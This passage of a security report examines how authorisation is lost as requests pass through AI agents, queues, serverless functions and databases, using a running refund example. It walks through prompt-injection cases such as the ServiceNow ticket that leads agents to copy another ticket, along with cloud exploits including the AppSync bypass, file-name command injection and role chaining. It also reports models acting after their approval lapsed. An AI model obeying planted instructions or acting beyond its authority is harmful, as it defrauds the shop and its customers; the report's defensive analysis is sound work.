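- The language models on offer support agent discovery, the feature that lets the platform look for another agent when one can't finish a task.
- Agents in the same channel automatically join the same team, and members of a team can call on each other.
- A newly published agent is discoverable unless someone changes the setting.

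The attack also needed the agents' tools to run without approval. AppOmni recommends a supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email, so that a person sees each action before it runs. An administrator who had only asked for a ticket to be categorised would have a fair chance of noticing a request to copy another ticket into it. AppOmni also advises putting agents into small teams with one task each, which would have left the sorting agent with no other agent to call on.

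ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello, quoted in The Hacker News, similarly called it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options." ServiceNow's position is defensible for each setting on its own, since the product is meant to let agents help each other. It is harder to defend for the combination, which lets anyone who can open a ticket use an administrator's rights, and AppOmni says administrators often don't realise that their agents have been grouped.

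AppOmni's article promotes its own product, AgentGuard, which monitors agents for this kind of behaviour. That commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how urgent the problem is. It is less reason to doubt how the attack works, because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. The article gives no success rate, and the demonstration ran on models that are now more than a year old, so we can't infer from it how often the same ticket would work today.

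In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this pattern as a confused deputy problem between agents. They think language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend narrowing the authority passed on at each delegation and checking it again at every privileged action. The ServiceNow case suggests that narrowing matters more. A fresh check against the administrator's rights would have approved everything, whereas authority limited to "read this ticket and set its category" would not have covered the other ticket.

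A much larger incident may also have involved an AI tool with too much access, but the evidence is thin. On 29 October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, linked the theft to overly broad access rights that the company may have granted when it introduced internal AI tools. Investigators had not confirmed the technical cause. We don't know which systems the tools could reach or whose permissions they used, so we can't say whether authorisation failed along a chain.

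### Many small calls, each permitted

An attacker can cause losses without exceeding anyone's limit on any single call. Suppose planted text leads Ben's agent to refund 60 northern orders at $95 each. Every order is in Ben's region and every amount is below $100, so a perfect check at every step would approve all 60, and the shop would lose $5,700. A cap on calls per minute might not help either, because 60 refunds spread over an eight-hour shift come to one every eight minutes.

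A(u), as defined earlier, is a set of single actions, so it can allow Ben to refund order 7731 but cannot limit the total he refunds. To limit the total, the shop needs a rule about the whole series of refunds, such as a daily limit of $500, and a component that keeps the running total. Ben's agent could then make five refunds, totalling $475, before the shop refused the sixth.

Somebody like Mara will have to approve any refunds above such a limit, even if a faulty batch of kettles arrives and Ben may have good reason to make 60 refunds in a day. The limit also has to cover the right unit. If it applies to each worker separately, an attacker whose tickets reach the agents of twelve workers can still take twelve times $475, which is again $5,700.

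Requests to read data can also combine to cause harm. Tallam describes *Semantic intent fragmentation* (2026), a study of attacks in which an agent system splits a legitimate-looking request into subtasks that are harmless individually but together break the company's security policy. Some of the attacks extended a task to far more records than it needed, and others combined details that jointly identify a person. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. That is too few scenarios to give a reliable rate for business systems in general, but the result shows that a filter that judges one subtask at a time can miss the harm. Tallam also cites work by Tianshi Li in which agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to named individuals through a series of searches, none of which raised an alarm on its own.

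### If prompt injection were solved

Many engineers hold that prompt injection is the only new security problem with agents. Tallam, of Kamiwaza AI, explains their argument by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers dealt with SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. The engineers argue that if someone finds an equivalent separation for language models, the remaining problems will be ordinary authentication, authorisation and network security, which engineers already understand.

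Tallam accepts the comparison but argues that a separate problem would remain even if no agent could be tricked. Suppose two agents retrieve data from different sources, and a third combines the data into an answer for a user. Someone still has to decide whether each agent may see its source, and whether the user may see the combination. Tallam calls this problem authorisation propagation and divides it into three sub-problems.

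Transitive delegation concerns how much authority an agent should have when it acts for a person or another agent. Giving every agent all of the user's rights grants too much access, but limiting each agent to its own rights may leave it unable to finish the job. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The retrieval agent has access to the deal documents but not to a restricted committee's workspace, which holds a memo about one such liability. The analyst may be entitled to a summary without the memo, but even with correct access control, that summary would be misleading if the system didn't tell the analyst that it left something out.

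Aggregation inference arises when a user is allowed to see each of the sources d₁, …, dⱼ but not necessarily the result r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ) that an agent computes from them. Statisticians and intelligence agencies have dealt with this problem for decades. Agents make it harder because f is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has specified, and because an agent may pick its sources as it works. Tallam regards the general case as unsolved.

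Temporal validity concerns when to check authorisation. A check at the start is simple but misses later changes. A check at each access is more accurate but may stop a job halfway, and a check before delivery may waste all the work. The choice is more pressing for agents because they act quickly. An agent that makes v calls a second with a token valid for T seconds can make up to v × T calls after losing the right to make them. At ten calls a second with a five-minute token, that is 3,000 calls. Tallam favours Vladyslav Parakhin's approach, which limits the number of operations between checks instead of the time. With a fresh check every 20 calls, the agent can make at most 20 unauthorised calls, however fast it runs.

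As evidence, Tallam reports three faults from a commercial AI platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, a gateway failed to tie a user's session to a workspace and fell back to a global login. In another, the system reported that a user had entered a workspace even though it had failed to confine the session to that workspace. The engineers fixed both by making the request fail if the session could not be restricted to a workspace. In the third, the platform could not prove that certain components came from a verified build, even though they presented valid credentials.

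These cases support the claim that authorisation can fail without injection. They are weaker support for the claim that agents have created a new kind of problem, because a web application without AI could have had the same two login faults. The third case is a gap in proof and involved no unauthorised access. Tallam acknowledges that three cases from one system don't prove the model.

A better test is to take the cases so far and ask which of two ideal repairs would have prevented each one.

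| Case | If the agent never followed planted text | If every step enforced the requester's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Ben misreads a ticket and refunds southern order 7731 | Still happens | Prevented |
| An employee openly asks an agent for everyone's salary | Still happens | Prevented |
| Planted text leads Ben's agent to refund a southern order | Prevented | Prevented |
| Planted text leads Ben's agent to refund 60 northern orders | Prevented | Still happens |
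| A ServiceNow ticket leads an administrator's agents to copy another ticket | Prevented | Still happens |

Those who treat injection as the root cause are right about the ServiceNow case, because without the planted text the administrator's agent would have categorised a ticket and done no harm. But injection does not explain Ben's misread ticket, or the flaws that Li and colleagues found in Mall4cloud and Newbee Mall, where no language model was involved. The history of SQL injection also supports Tallam's view, since access control remained hard after programmers learned to separate commands from text.

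Tallam's claim of novelty is less convincing. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about remembered permissions in 1975, and Hardy's compiler had the delegation problem about two years later. Agents mainly change who can exploit these old gaps. If a refund function lacked a regional check, the risk used to come from mistaken or dishonest employees. When an agent reads the tickets, any customer who writes one may be able to exploit the gap too. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so a shop can't rely on the model to refuse bad requests in place of the check.

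## Queues and event buses

A refund function can apply the missing regional check only if it can identify who asked for the refund. In Ben's chain, that information is lost at the queue because the refund service receives Ben's token but puts only the order number and the amount in its message.

### What a message carries

AWS's *ReceiveMessage* lists what a program gets when it reads from Amazon's queue service. The writer supplies some of it, and the queue service adds the rest if the reader asks for it. If the refund service sent Ben's message at 14:00, the main parts would be:

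| Part of the message | Who sets it | Value for Ben's refund |
|---|---|---|
| Body | The writer | Order 7731, amount 95 |
| Message attributes (optional extra fields) | The writer | None |
| Sender ID | The queue service | The refund service's role |
| Time sent | The queue service | 14:00 |
| Approximate number of times received | The queue service | 1 |

Only the sender ID helps with authorisation. The function can use it to reject messages from any program other than the refund service, so a stray program with access to the queue could no longer cause payments. But Ben's and Mara's requests both arrive with the refund service's ID, so the function can't use it to tell them apart. The message also includes a digest, a short value computed from the body, which lets the function detect damage in transit. Anyone can compute a digest, so unlike a signature, it isn't evidence of who wrote the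 message.

An event bus removes even more information about where a message came from. It receives events from many publishers and forwards each one to the targets that its rules select. If the shop put a bus between the refund service and the queue, the bus would be the sender, and the queue would have no record of its own that the refund service was involved.

The engineers could add the requester's name to the body, as in {order 7731, amount 95, requester Ben}. The function could then look up Ben's region and refuse, but it would be relying on an unverified name that any program with permission to write to the queue can set. Suppose the returns desk has its own program that writes to the same queue. Because of a bug, or planted text if the program is an AI agent, it sends {order 7731, amount 95, requester Mara}. The function finds that Mara may refund southern orders and pays. The regional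 check has run correctly but on the wrong person, and the shop's audit log attributes the refund to Mara.

The field is still useful if the refund service is the only permitted writer and always copies the name from a verified token. The function then relies on the refund service's code being correct, which may be acceptable when one team runs both. With more writers, the function needs something a writer cannot forge, such as a statement signed by the identity service.

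Some platforms attach the user's identity to events themselves. In Google's app platform Firebase, an event's record can include the ID of the user whose request triggered it, if available, according to Firebase's *EventContext interface*. This works well if Ben's own request triggers the event. If a refund service makes the write for him, the triggering request comes from the service, so the record doesn't identify Ben.

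### Rules that name a cloud service

A company can attach an access rule directly to a queue, specifying who may write to it. The permitted writer can be a role, such as the refund service's, or a whole cloud service. Suppose the shop's warehouse uploads lists of returned goods to a storage bucket called shop-returns, and Amazon's storage service, S3, reports each new file to the refund queue. The engineers might write this rule:

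```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "sqs:SendMessage",
  "Principal": {"Service": "s3.amazonaws.com"},
  "Resource": "arn:aws:sqs:eu-west-1:111122223333:refunds"
}
```

The last line is an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which identifies one particular resource, and 111122223333 is the shop's account number.

Because S3 works for every AWS customer, the rule is less strict than it looks. AWS warns that a rule like this authorises the service and "not the actor who configured" it. A stranger could create a bucket in their own account, tell S3 to report new files to the shop's queue, and upload a file. They would need the queue's ARN but no permissions in the shop's account. Taylor-MacLean and Keogh (2023), in *Dangers of a Service as a Principal in AWS Resource-Based Policies*, demonstrated this attack on a topic, which, unlike a queue, forwards every message to all its subscribers. They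 thought an attacker could do little with most topics beyond flooding or deceiving the subscribers. The danger is greater when a message starts automated work, as it does in the shop.

The remedy is to add a condition to the rule:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {"aws:SourceAccount": "111122223333"},
  "ArnEquals": {"aws:SourceArn": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-returns"}
}
```

When an AWS service makes a request on a customer's behalf, it supplies the account and the ARN of the resource it is acting for. The stranger cannot choose these values, so the queue refuses their message. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention in Amazon EventBridge* explains that a rule must test both values when the ARN contains no account number, as with a storage bucket. If the shop deleted shop-returns, somebody else could create a bucket with that name, and a rule that tested only the ARN would accept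 messages from the new bucket.

Together, the two tests prove that S3 sent the message on behalf of the shop-returns bucket in the shop's own account. They don't show who uploaded the file, whether that person may request refunds, or whether the goods came back. If Ben can upload files to the bucket, he can list southern order 7731 in one of them and both tests will pass.

The condition also works only when the service itself makes the call. The refund service writes under its own role, so its rule has to name the role instead. Amazon's event bus, EventBridge, can work either way. According to AWS's *Using resource-based policies for Amazon EventBridge*, the bus uses a role if the customer has configured one, and otherwise relies on the rule attached to the target. With a role, a stranger's bus fails the queue's check because the stranger's role isn't on the list. But the role has its own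 rule, called a trust policy, for who may assume it, and this rule can have the same weakness. The example trust policy in AWS's guidance on confused deputies includes both source tests, but the one in AWS's *Sending events to an Amazon service in another account in EventBridge* includes neither, so an engineer who copies the latter gets the weaker version.

Engineers also omit the condition because of scale. A company with hundreds of buckets in several accounts would have to list each one, and Taylor-MacLean and Keogh found that people avoid this by naming the whole service. Automated security tools often failed to flag the missing condition. AWS's web console blocked a rule that named its gateway service as a function's caller without giving a source, but the command-line tool accepted the same rule.

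AWS also offers conditions that cover a whole organisation or one of its units, so the rule stays short as the company adds accounts. These conditions are less strict, because any bucket in the organisation or unit qualifies, including one a junior developer set up for testing.

Google Cloud's storage service instead sends each customer project's notifications under a separate identity, called a service agent. A rule that names the shop's service agent therefore excludes other customers without an extra condition. But the rule does not distinguish between buckets within the project, so it is closer to Amazon's account test than to the test of a particular resource.

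### The AppSync flaw

A cloud provider can also check the source inside its own service, so customers don't have to. In 2022, a flaw in AWS AppSync, a service for building APIs, showed the risk of relying on that check alone.

An AppSync API often needs to read a database or call another AWS service. The customer creates a role with the necessary permissions and a trust policy that lets AppSync assume it. The usual policy named AppSync with no source condition, so it did not restrict which customer AppSync could act for. Instead, when a customer connected an API to a role, AppSync itself checked the account number in the role's ARN and refused the connection if the role belonged to someone else.

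Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) describes how its researchers bypassed this check. AppSync accepted request field names in any capitalisation, but it checked the account only when the role's field name had the standard capitalisation. Otherwise, it used the role without checking the account. An attacker who knew the ARN of a role that trusted AppSync could connect that role to an API in their own account, then read or change whatever the role could access. In Datadog's example, this was a company's entire database of private events.

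Datadog reported the flaw on 1 September 2022. AWS reproduced it the next day and released a fix on 6 September. AWS (2022) then searched its logs back to the launch of AppSync and found that the only activity of this kind was between the researcher's own accounts, so no customer was affected.

Customers would have had trouble establishing this themselves. Their logs showed AppSync as the caller, so an attacker who knew which data to request could have been mistaken for the company's own API. The requester was missing from the logs for the same reason that Ben is missing from the queue message.

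AWS recommends source conditions even where a service makes its own check, and the AppSync case supports that advice. When AppSync's check failed, a condition in the victim's trust policy could still have blocked the attacker, provided that AppSync reported the source account correctly.

### Messages that arrive late or twice

Even when nothing is wrong, a message can be old by the time a function reads it, because the queue may have a backlog or engineers may have set a delivery delay, which AWS allows up to 15 minutes. Failures add more time, since Amazon's queue waits 30 seconds by default before making an unfinished message available again. After repeated failures, the queue can move the message to a dead-letter queue, a separate store for messages that no reader could process. An engineer who fixes the fault on Friday and sends the stored messages back may trigger refunds that support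 workers requested on Monday.

The same mechanisms produce duplicates. If the refund function takes 40 seconds, the message reappears after 30 and a second copy of the function can start on it. AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* describes a rarer cause, in which a server storing the message is unavailable when the reader deletes it, so that server's copy survives. AWS advises customers to make their programs idempotent, so that processing a message twice has the same effect as processing it once. The shop could give each refund an identifier and have the database reject a second row with the same identifier. The order number would be a poor choice, since a customer may return two kettles from one order.

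Amazon also offers a stricter kind of queue, called FIFO, which discards repeated messages from the sender. According to AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS*, this only covers repeats within five minutes, so a refund service that tries again after six minutes creates a second message. One setting detects repeats by comparing message bodies but not their attributes. If the shop kept the requester's name in an attribute, and Mara made a legitimate request for order 7731 a minute after Ben's unauthorised one, the queue would discard Mara's request as a repeat and keep Ben's.

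AI agents make repeated requests harder to recognise. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that ordinary software retries with the same identifier, whereas an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. Ben's agent might request $95, get no answer, and then request $60 and $35 separately. The shop could pay all three amounts unless it ties them to something that stays the same, such as the customer's claim for one broken kettle. Withdrawing the agent's access at that point would block further attempts but would not reveal whether the first request had gone through. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the unresolved request and counting it against the limit until the service confirms the outcome.

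### Ben loses his role while the message waits

Suppose that at 14:00 Ben requests a $95 refund on a northern order, which he is entitled to do. The gateway approves it, and the refund service puts a message on the queue. At 14:10 an administrator removes his support role. Because of a backlog, the function doesn't read the message until 14:20. Giving Ben a token that expires after five minutes would make no difference, because the message doesn't contain the token.

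The function could honour the decision Ben made at 14:00. He had the right to make it, the customer's kettle is still broken, and somebody may already have promised the money. If Ben has only moved to the marketing department, refusing the refund would deny the customer money because of a staff change. Companies don't normally cancel everything a departing employee approved that day. Honouring the decision is also simpler, because the function doesn't need Ben's identity or a working connection to the system that stores his role.

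But the administrator may have removed Ben's role because the agent had started issuing refunds on instructions planted in tickets. In that case, the shop most needs to stop the messages still on the queue, because processing them lets the attack continue until the backlog clears. Checking Ben's role again at 14:20 prevents this, but each message needs a trustworthy record of who made the request, and the function has to wait or refuse if the role system is down.

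GitLab's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026) records that OpenClaw, an AI agent program, didn't check actions queued for connected machines against the current command policy at delivery, so an action could still run after the operator had tightened the rules. The advisory rates the flaw as low in severity, at 3.7 out of 10. According to Corgea, a security company that lists such flaws, the fix checks each action again at delivery. That was clearly the right choice here, since an operator who forbids a command presumably doesn't want it to run, even if it is already queued.

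Spending limits are harder, because a second check can reject a request that should succeed. Say Ben has refunded $380 of his $500 daily limit, and a fifth refund of $95 is waiting. If a later $95 refund is processed first, the total reaches $475, and a fresh check then rejects the earlier one. Peng and Wu (2026) measured both the benefit and the drawback of a second check in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. With 256 competing transfers and a budget for 50, systems that checked first and paid afterwards let about 80 through. Checking again at payment kept spending within the budget. But in another test, where some transfers waited one second for a person's approval, the second check invalidated every waiting approval, because rival transfers had used the money in the meantime. Peng and Wu designed the test to produce such rivals, so the result doesn't indicate how often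 this happens in ordinary business.

Peng and Wu propose reserving the money when the request arrives. The shop would set aside $95 for Ben's fifth refund at 14:00, leaving $25, and turn down the later request immediately, while Ben is still there to see the refusal. In the test, reservations preserved every waiting approval. They work only if every program that spends from the budget uses the same system, and Peng and Wu leave payments through outside companies to future work. Reservations also can't settle what to do about Ben's role, because a role isn't a quantity the shop can set aside.

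Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a compromise that does cover roles. An approval service issues a permit for one exact action, which can be used once, before a set time. The service that makes the change uses up the permit in the same indivisible operation as the change, so nobody's rights can be lost between the check and the write. A duplicate message fails because its permit has already been used. If the shop withdraws Ben's rights, the permit remains usable until it expires. If the permit lasts τ and each computer's clock is within ε of the true time, the change can happen at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issued the permit. For a ten-minute permit and clocks accurate to a second, that is ten minutes and two seconds.

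With a ten-minute permit, Ben's refund would fail at 14:20, and the function would have to ask for a new permit, which Ben can no longer get. A thirty-minute permit would let the refund through. The shop can therefore choose how long an old decision counts, and a shorter period is workable if a failed refund goes to Mara for review instead of disappearing. Very short periods can also lead to too many approval requests. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who must approve too often grow tired of it and grant broad, lasting permissions to make the requests stop.

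Leaving this to the agent works much less well. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through, and told them in advance that they could act only while the approval and its conditions held. When nothing alerted the models to the change, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A timely notice reduced these counts to one and zero. In Ben's chain, even a prompt notice would come too late, because the agent finished its part at 14:00 and cannot take the message back.

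## Serverless functions and their permissions

After the queue, Ben's refund reaches a serverless function. An attacker can misuse a function if they can influence text in its input and its execution role permits something they want. *FaaSGuard* (2025), a study of security for an open-source serverless platform, lists malicious events and badly scoped roles among the attack categories that researchers discuss most. Engineers have to fix input and permissions separately, because how carefully a function's code is written doesn't determine how broad its role is.

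### Input that no web filter has inspected

When a file upload starts a function, the function receives an event with fields such as the file's size and its name, which the uploader chose. If the function puts that name into a command for the operating system or a database, the system may also run any part of the name that reads as a further command. Engineers call this event-data injection. It resembles prompt injection, but a command interpreter is much more predictable than a language model, so an attack that works once will usually work every time.

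Segal, Zin and Shulman's *Serverless architectures Security Top 10* ranks event-data injection first. Web developers know to distrust form input, but a function's input can also come from emails, queue messages, database changes or new code in a repository. The web application firewalls that many companies put in front of their websites look for signs of known attacks, but they inspect only web traffic, so they don't protect a function triggered by a queue or a storage event. An upload is a web request, but it usually bypasses the firewall because it goes straight to the storage service. Rules on who may write to a queue limit where messages come from, but they don't make the text inside safe.

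In *Event Injection*, Daly describes being sceptical of such attacks and then trying one. The name of an uploaded file turned a routine database insertion into a command to delete every row in the table. Daly concedes that the example is a bit contrived, but thinks a developer could easily trust a file name because it comes from Amazon's own storage service.

Chierici (2022), of the security company Sysdig, demonstrated a similar attack on a system command in *Vulnerable AWS Lambda Function*. In the test set-up, anyone could upload files to a storage bucket, and a function labelled each file with its size. To measure a file, the function built a command from the file's name without checking it. Chierici showed how an outsider could guess this from the labels alone and upload a file whose name contained an extra command. The function ran the command and sent out its temporary credentials.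 Chierici then used them to log in to the cloud account from another computer, with all the permissions of the function's role.

The code is easy to fix once somebody notices the problem. Chierici recommends accepting only names that contain expected characters. Segal and colleagues also recommend interfaces that keep the user's text separate from the command, a defence also used against SQL injection. Closing the bucket to the public would have stopped the outsider Chierici describes, but not an attacker working through someone who has permission to upload.

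### An agent that may only upload files

Suppose the shop's support agent saves the photos that customers send of damaged goods. The agent's token permits only uploads to one bucket, so the agent can't issue refunds, read other files or start functions directly. Each upload starts a function that makes a thumbnail, using a command that includes the file's name.

A customer attaches a photo whose filename contains a malicious command, and the agent saves it under that name. The entry check passes because the agent may upload to this bucket. The command then runs inside the thumbnail function, under that function's role. In the earlier notation, the first action, a₁, is the permitted upload, and what happens next depends only on A(p), the function's rights.

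This attack works without prompt injection. If the agent copies the customer's file name exactly, as it is meant to, it delivers the command even if the model ignores every planted instruction. If the agent makes up its own file names, the attacker has to influence its choice, perhaps through text in the ticket. A simple defence is for the application to save each photo under a random identifier, so that neither the customer nor the model chooses the name.

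The damage an attacker can do through a serverless function depends on the role given to the function's identity. In *The Risk of Exposed Cloud Functions and How to Harden*, de Jong (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, frequently finds functions that anyone on the internet can call without logging in, but does not say how many of its clients had them. On Google Cloud, an attacker who can run commands in a function can get an hour-long token for its service identity. If the function uses the default identity with the broad Editor role, the attacker effectively controls the whole project. They can read or delete most of its data and create new accounts to keep their access. De Jong recommends giving each function its own identity that can reach only the buckets and secrets it needs.

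### Why functions have more permissions than they need

According to AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role*, a developer creates a role, attaches policies that list the permitted actions and resources, and adds a trust policy that lets Lambda assume the role. The developer then selects this role, or an existing one, when creating the function. AWS acknowledges that developers sometimes grant extra permissions while building a function, and advises them to remove these before release.

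Segal and colleagues note that an application may have hundreds of functions, and that managing a role for each becomes so tedious that some organisations use one role for all of them. Liu and colleagues observe that a shared role tends to accumulate permissions as developers add and change functions, and every function that uses the role gets them all.

The newest measurement is *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), which examined 789 AWS applications from public code repositories and found that 88.6% used a single set of permissions for all their functions. One of these was a task list whose five functions each needed one database permission but shared a set of six, so the function that displayed tasks could also delete them.

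The tool PrivLess analyses a function's code to find which cloud operations it calls, then compares the permissions those operations require with the ones the developer granted. It found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications it analysed. Shin and colleagues cite a figure of 98% from the security vendor Check Point, but that is a percentage of functions rather than applications.

The median application had nine permissions and needed one. On average, developers had granted 285 times as many permissions as the code needed, but wildcards inflate this figure. A wildcard such as `s3:*` grants every storage operation at once, and the 184 applications with wildcards account for about 98% of all the permissions granted. Permissions that could help an attacker gain further privileges appeared in 93 applications, but only 19 of those needed them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta give the 93 as 18.8%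 of applications, but 93 of 789 is 11.8%.

PrivLess can miss calls made through third-party libraries and so report a necessary permission as excess. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested 31 functions with reduced permissions, and only one broke for this reason, but they couldn't deploy nine of them on AWS itself. The sample covers only public projects that define permissions in their code, so the rates may differ inside companies.

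### How permissions combine

Removing unnecessary permissions doesn't make the remaining ones safe. Liu and colleagues presented a tool at the security conference NDSS in February 2026 that looks for permissions an attacker could chain together. They assume that the attacker already controls one function, either through a flaw like the one Chierici demonstrated or with an insider's help. From there, the attacker tries to take over the whole cloud account, and then other accounts. Liu and colleagues distinguish three patterns:

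| Pattern | What the attacker does | Confirmed applications |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Uses the function's own role to gain administrator rights | 6 |
| Through another function | Creates or changes a function so that it runs the attacker's code under a more powerful role | 3 |
| Across accounts | Shares infected code from one account, which functions in another account then load | 3 |

The main example of the direct pattern is aws-deployment-framework, an application developed by AWS. Its six functions share one execution role, LambdaRole, which permits `sts:AssumeRole`, the action of taking on another role, on every role in the account. An attacker who controlled any one of the functions, such as StackWaiter, could therefore become an administrator if the administrator role's trust policy allowed it. AWS acknowledged the problem, which received a high-severity entry in the CVE list, the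 public catalogue of known security flaws.

One function in another AWS application, api-gateway-dev-portal, could both create new functions and assign roles to them, which can be a dangerous combination. If the same account also had aws-deployment-framework installed, an attacker could use this function to create another containing their own code and give the new function the role from aws-deployment-framework, without breaking into that application. A reviewer who examined either application alone would miss this chain.

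The cross-account pattern uses Lambda layers, which are packages of shared code that AWS loads when a function starts. An attacker who has taken over account A publishes a layer with hidden code. If someone in account B attaches the layer to a function, the hidden code runs in account B. In Liu and colleagues' example, the function belongs to Coralogix-Lambda-Manager, which has permission to reconfigure any function in its account. The attacker can use that permission to attach the layer to aws-deployment-framework's functions in account B, and then take over the account through LambdaRole.

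An account may have hundreds of functions, so the tool doesn't test every combination of permissions. It first reads all the roles and keeps only functions with at least one permission from a list of risky ones compiled in earlier research. Then it builds the chains in stages:

1. It marks each function whose permissions allow a direct takeover of the account.
2. It looks for functions that could hijack one of the marked functions.
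3. It compares pairs of accounts. The first must contain a chain from stage 1 or 2. The second must contain such a chain as well, plus a function that could spread infected code to others.

The published algorithm doesn't check whether the second account uses any code from the first, so a route found in stage 3 would open only if someone attached an infected layer. The tool is fast enough for routine use, taking under two and a half minutes for 200 applications.

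Liu and colleagues analysed 308 applications from AWS's public repository that had more than ten deployments and their own access rules, and all 55 applications from Alibaba Cloud's repository. The tool flagged 26 applications on AWS and two on Alibaba Cloud. Developers or vendors confirmed the findings for ten of the AWS applications and both Alibaba Cloud ones, which led to five CVEs, six acknowledgements and one bounty.

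Liu and colleagues describe all 28 applications as vulnerable, but 16 of these cases were unconfirmed. Between 43% and 100% of the tool's reports were correct, depending on how many of the 16 are real flaws. The researchers report no false-positive rate and had no list of known flaws to compare against, so they could not tell how many the tool missed. Six of the 12 confirmed cases follow the direct pattern, in which one role is enough, so they are better evidence of careless permissions than of chaining. One of these roles had full administrator access.

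The other six support the argument that chaining is a separate problem, because some of the permissions involved may be necessary. For example, AWS's autodeploy-layer has a function called DeployToExistingFunctions that could reconfigure every function in the account. Its name suggests that this is its job, so removing unused permissions would probably leave this one in place. Liu and colleagues recommend naming specific resources instead of using wildcards, and not letting several functions share a powerful role. They also advise customers to run the tool after installing any new application, because the new application may complete a chain with one already installed.

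### Deriving narrower roles automatically

Writing a precise role for every function by hand is slow, so several tools try to automate it. AWS offers one that reads a function's logs over a chosen period and drafts a policy with only the permissions the function used. The draft can leave out permissions for rare tasks. If the shop's refund function has to reverse a failed refund once a year, a month of logs probably won't include that task.

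ALPS, which Shin and colleagues presented in March 2026, derives a function's permissions from its code instead. It finds each call to a cloud service, traces the variables to identify the resource, and translates the call into the permission it requires. For a function that saves files in one bucket, the resulting policy permits only saving to that bucket. A language model then adds a check to the function's code that blocks any cloud call not on a list of permitted services, resources and actions. If an administrator later grants the function's role more permissions, the check still enforces the original list.

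Shin and colleagues ran ALPS on 8,322 functions written for AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. They report that it derived policies at the finest level of detail for 7,891 functions (94.8%), although their breakdown by platform and language adds up to 7,991 (96.0%). Most failures were functions that choose their resources while running or make calls that need a wildcard. Both percentages measure how often ALPS produced a policy at that level of detail, not how often the policy was correct. The added check slowed functions by an average of 3.9 milliseconds on AWS, 5.5 on Google Cloud and 7.2 on Azure, and raised running costs by about 4% to 7%.

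There is less evidence that ALPS stops attacks. Shin and colleagues tested it on one staged case, in which function A needed only its own database but had permission to start any other function. Function A started function B to get data written to a second database that A had no permission to use. With ALPS in place, the call to B failed. They assessed the language model's code mainly by its similarity to reference code, which is weak evidence that the checks work in every function.

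The check also runs only inside the function. An attacker who steals the function's credentials, as in Chierici's demonstration, can avoid the check by making calls from another computer. The narrower role would still restrict those calls, so it is probably the more valuable half of ALPS.

### Checking the order in which functions run

An older proposal checks whether a function runs at the right point in the chain. *Guarding Serverless Applications with SecLambda* (Jegan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that pauses each function's outgoing requests and compares them with a graph of expected behaviour. A second graph records the order in which functions normally run. If users must pass through a login function before they reach an upload function, SecLambda can block an attacker who starts the upload function directly. It also counts repetitions, so a function that normally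 saves one photo can't save a thousand, even though its role sets no limit.

SecLambda learns the graphs from test runs, so it may block legitimate work that the tests didn't cover. Jegan and colleagues tested three applications for 1,000 rounds each. For HelloRetail, a retail application with 12 functions, the behaviour recorded in a single round covered only about 40% of the rounds. SecLambda needed recordings from 583 rounds before it would have let all the legitimate requests through, compared with seven for another of the applications. In a separate speed test, requests took 8% to 13% longer with SecLambda, depending on the function's memory.

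Jegan and colleagues acknowledge that SecLambda can't stop an attack that follows the normal sequence of steps, or one that changes only the data. The southern refund is an example of both, because every component runs in its usual sequence and only the order number is wrong. A later section covers systems that try to stop such attacks by tracking the data itself.

### What a perfect role still permits

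Suppose the shop follows all this advice, and its refund function has its own role, which can only read one queue and add rows to one table. An attacker who took control of the function could no longer read customer records, change other functions or take over the account. They could still add refund rows for any order and any amount, because only the gateway enforces the $100 limit. These refunds would be expensive, but would cost the shop much less than losing the whole account.

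The perfect role does nothing to stop Ben's southern refund. Let N(u) be the set of actions that the function must be able to take for requester u. A single function that serves k requesters needs at least the permissions in

R = N(u₁) ∪ N(u₂) ∪ … ∪ N(uₖ).

Any role with fewer permissions than R would block somebody's legitimate work. Mara may refund order 7731, so R includes that refund, even when Ben requests it. The check ALPS adds has the same limit, because it depends on the service, the resource and the action but not on the requester.

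Engineers can sometimes avoid this by splitting the function. The shop could have one refund function for northern orders and another for southern orders, each with its own queue, table and role. The refund service, which still has Ben's token, would refuse to put his requests on the southern queue. A mistake in the northern function could then never cause a southern refund.

This is practical for two regions, but not for a shop with a million customers, each of whom may see only their own orders. Nobody could maintain a million functions and roles, so one function has to serve all the customers, and its role has to allow access to every customer's orders.

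## Databases: stored text, triggers and row-level rules

The refund function finishes by adding a row to a database. Databases keep text for years, and other programs later read it with permissions that its writer never had. An attacker can therefore store text that later causes harm through a program they cannot reach directly.

### Text that becomes dangerous later

Suppose a customer of Ben's shop enters a delivery name that contains a database command. The web form correctly sends the name to the database separately from its own command, so the database stores the name as plain text instead of running it. A month later, a reporting program reads the name and pastes it into a new command. The database then runs the customer's text with the reporting program's rights.

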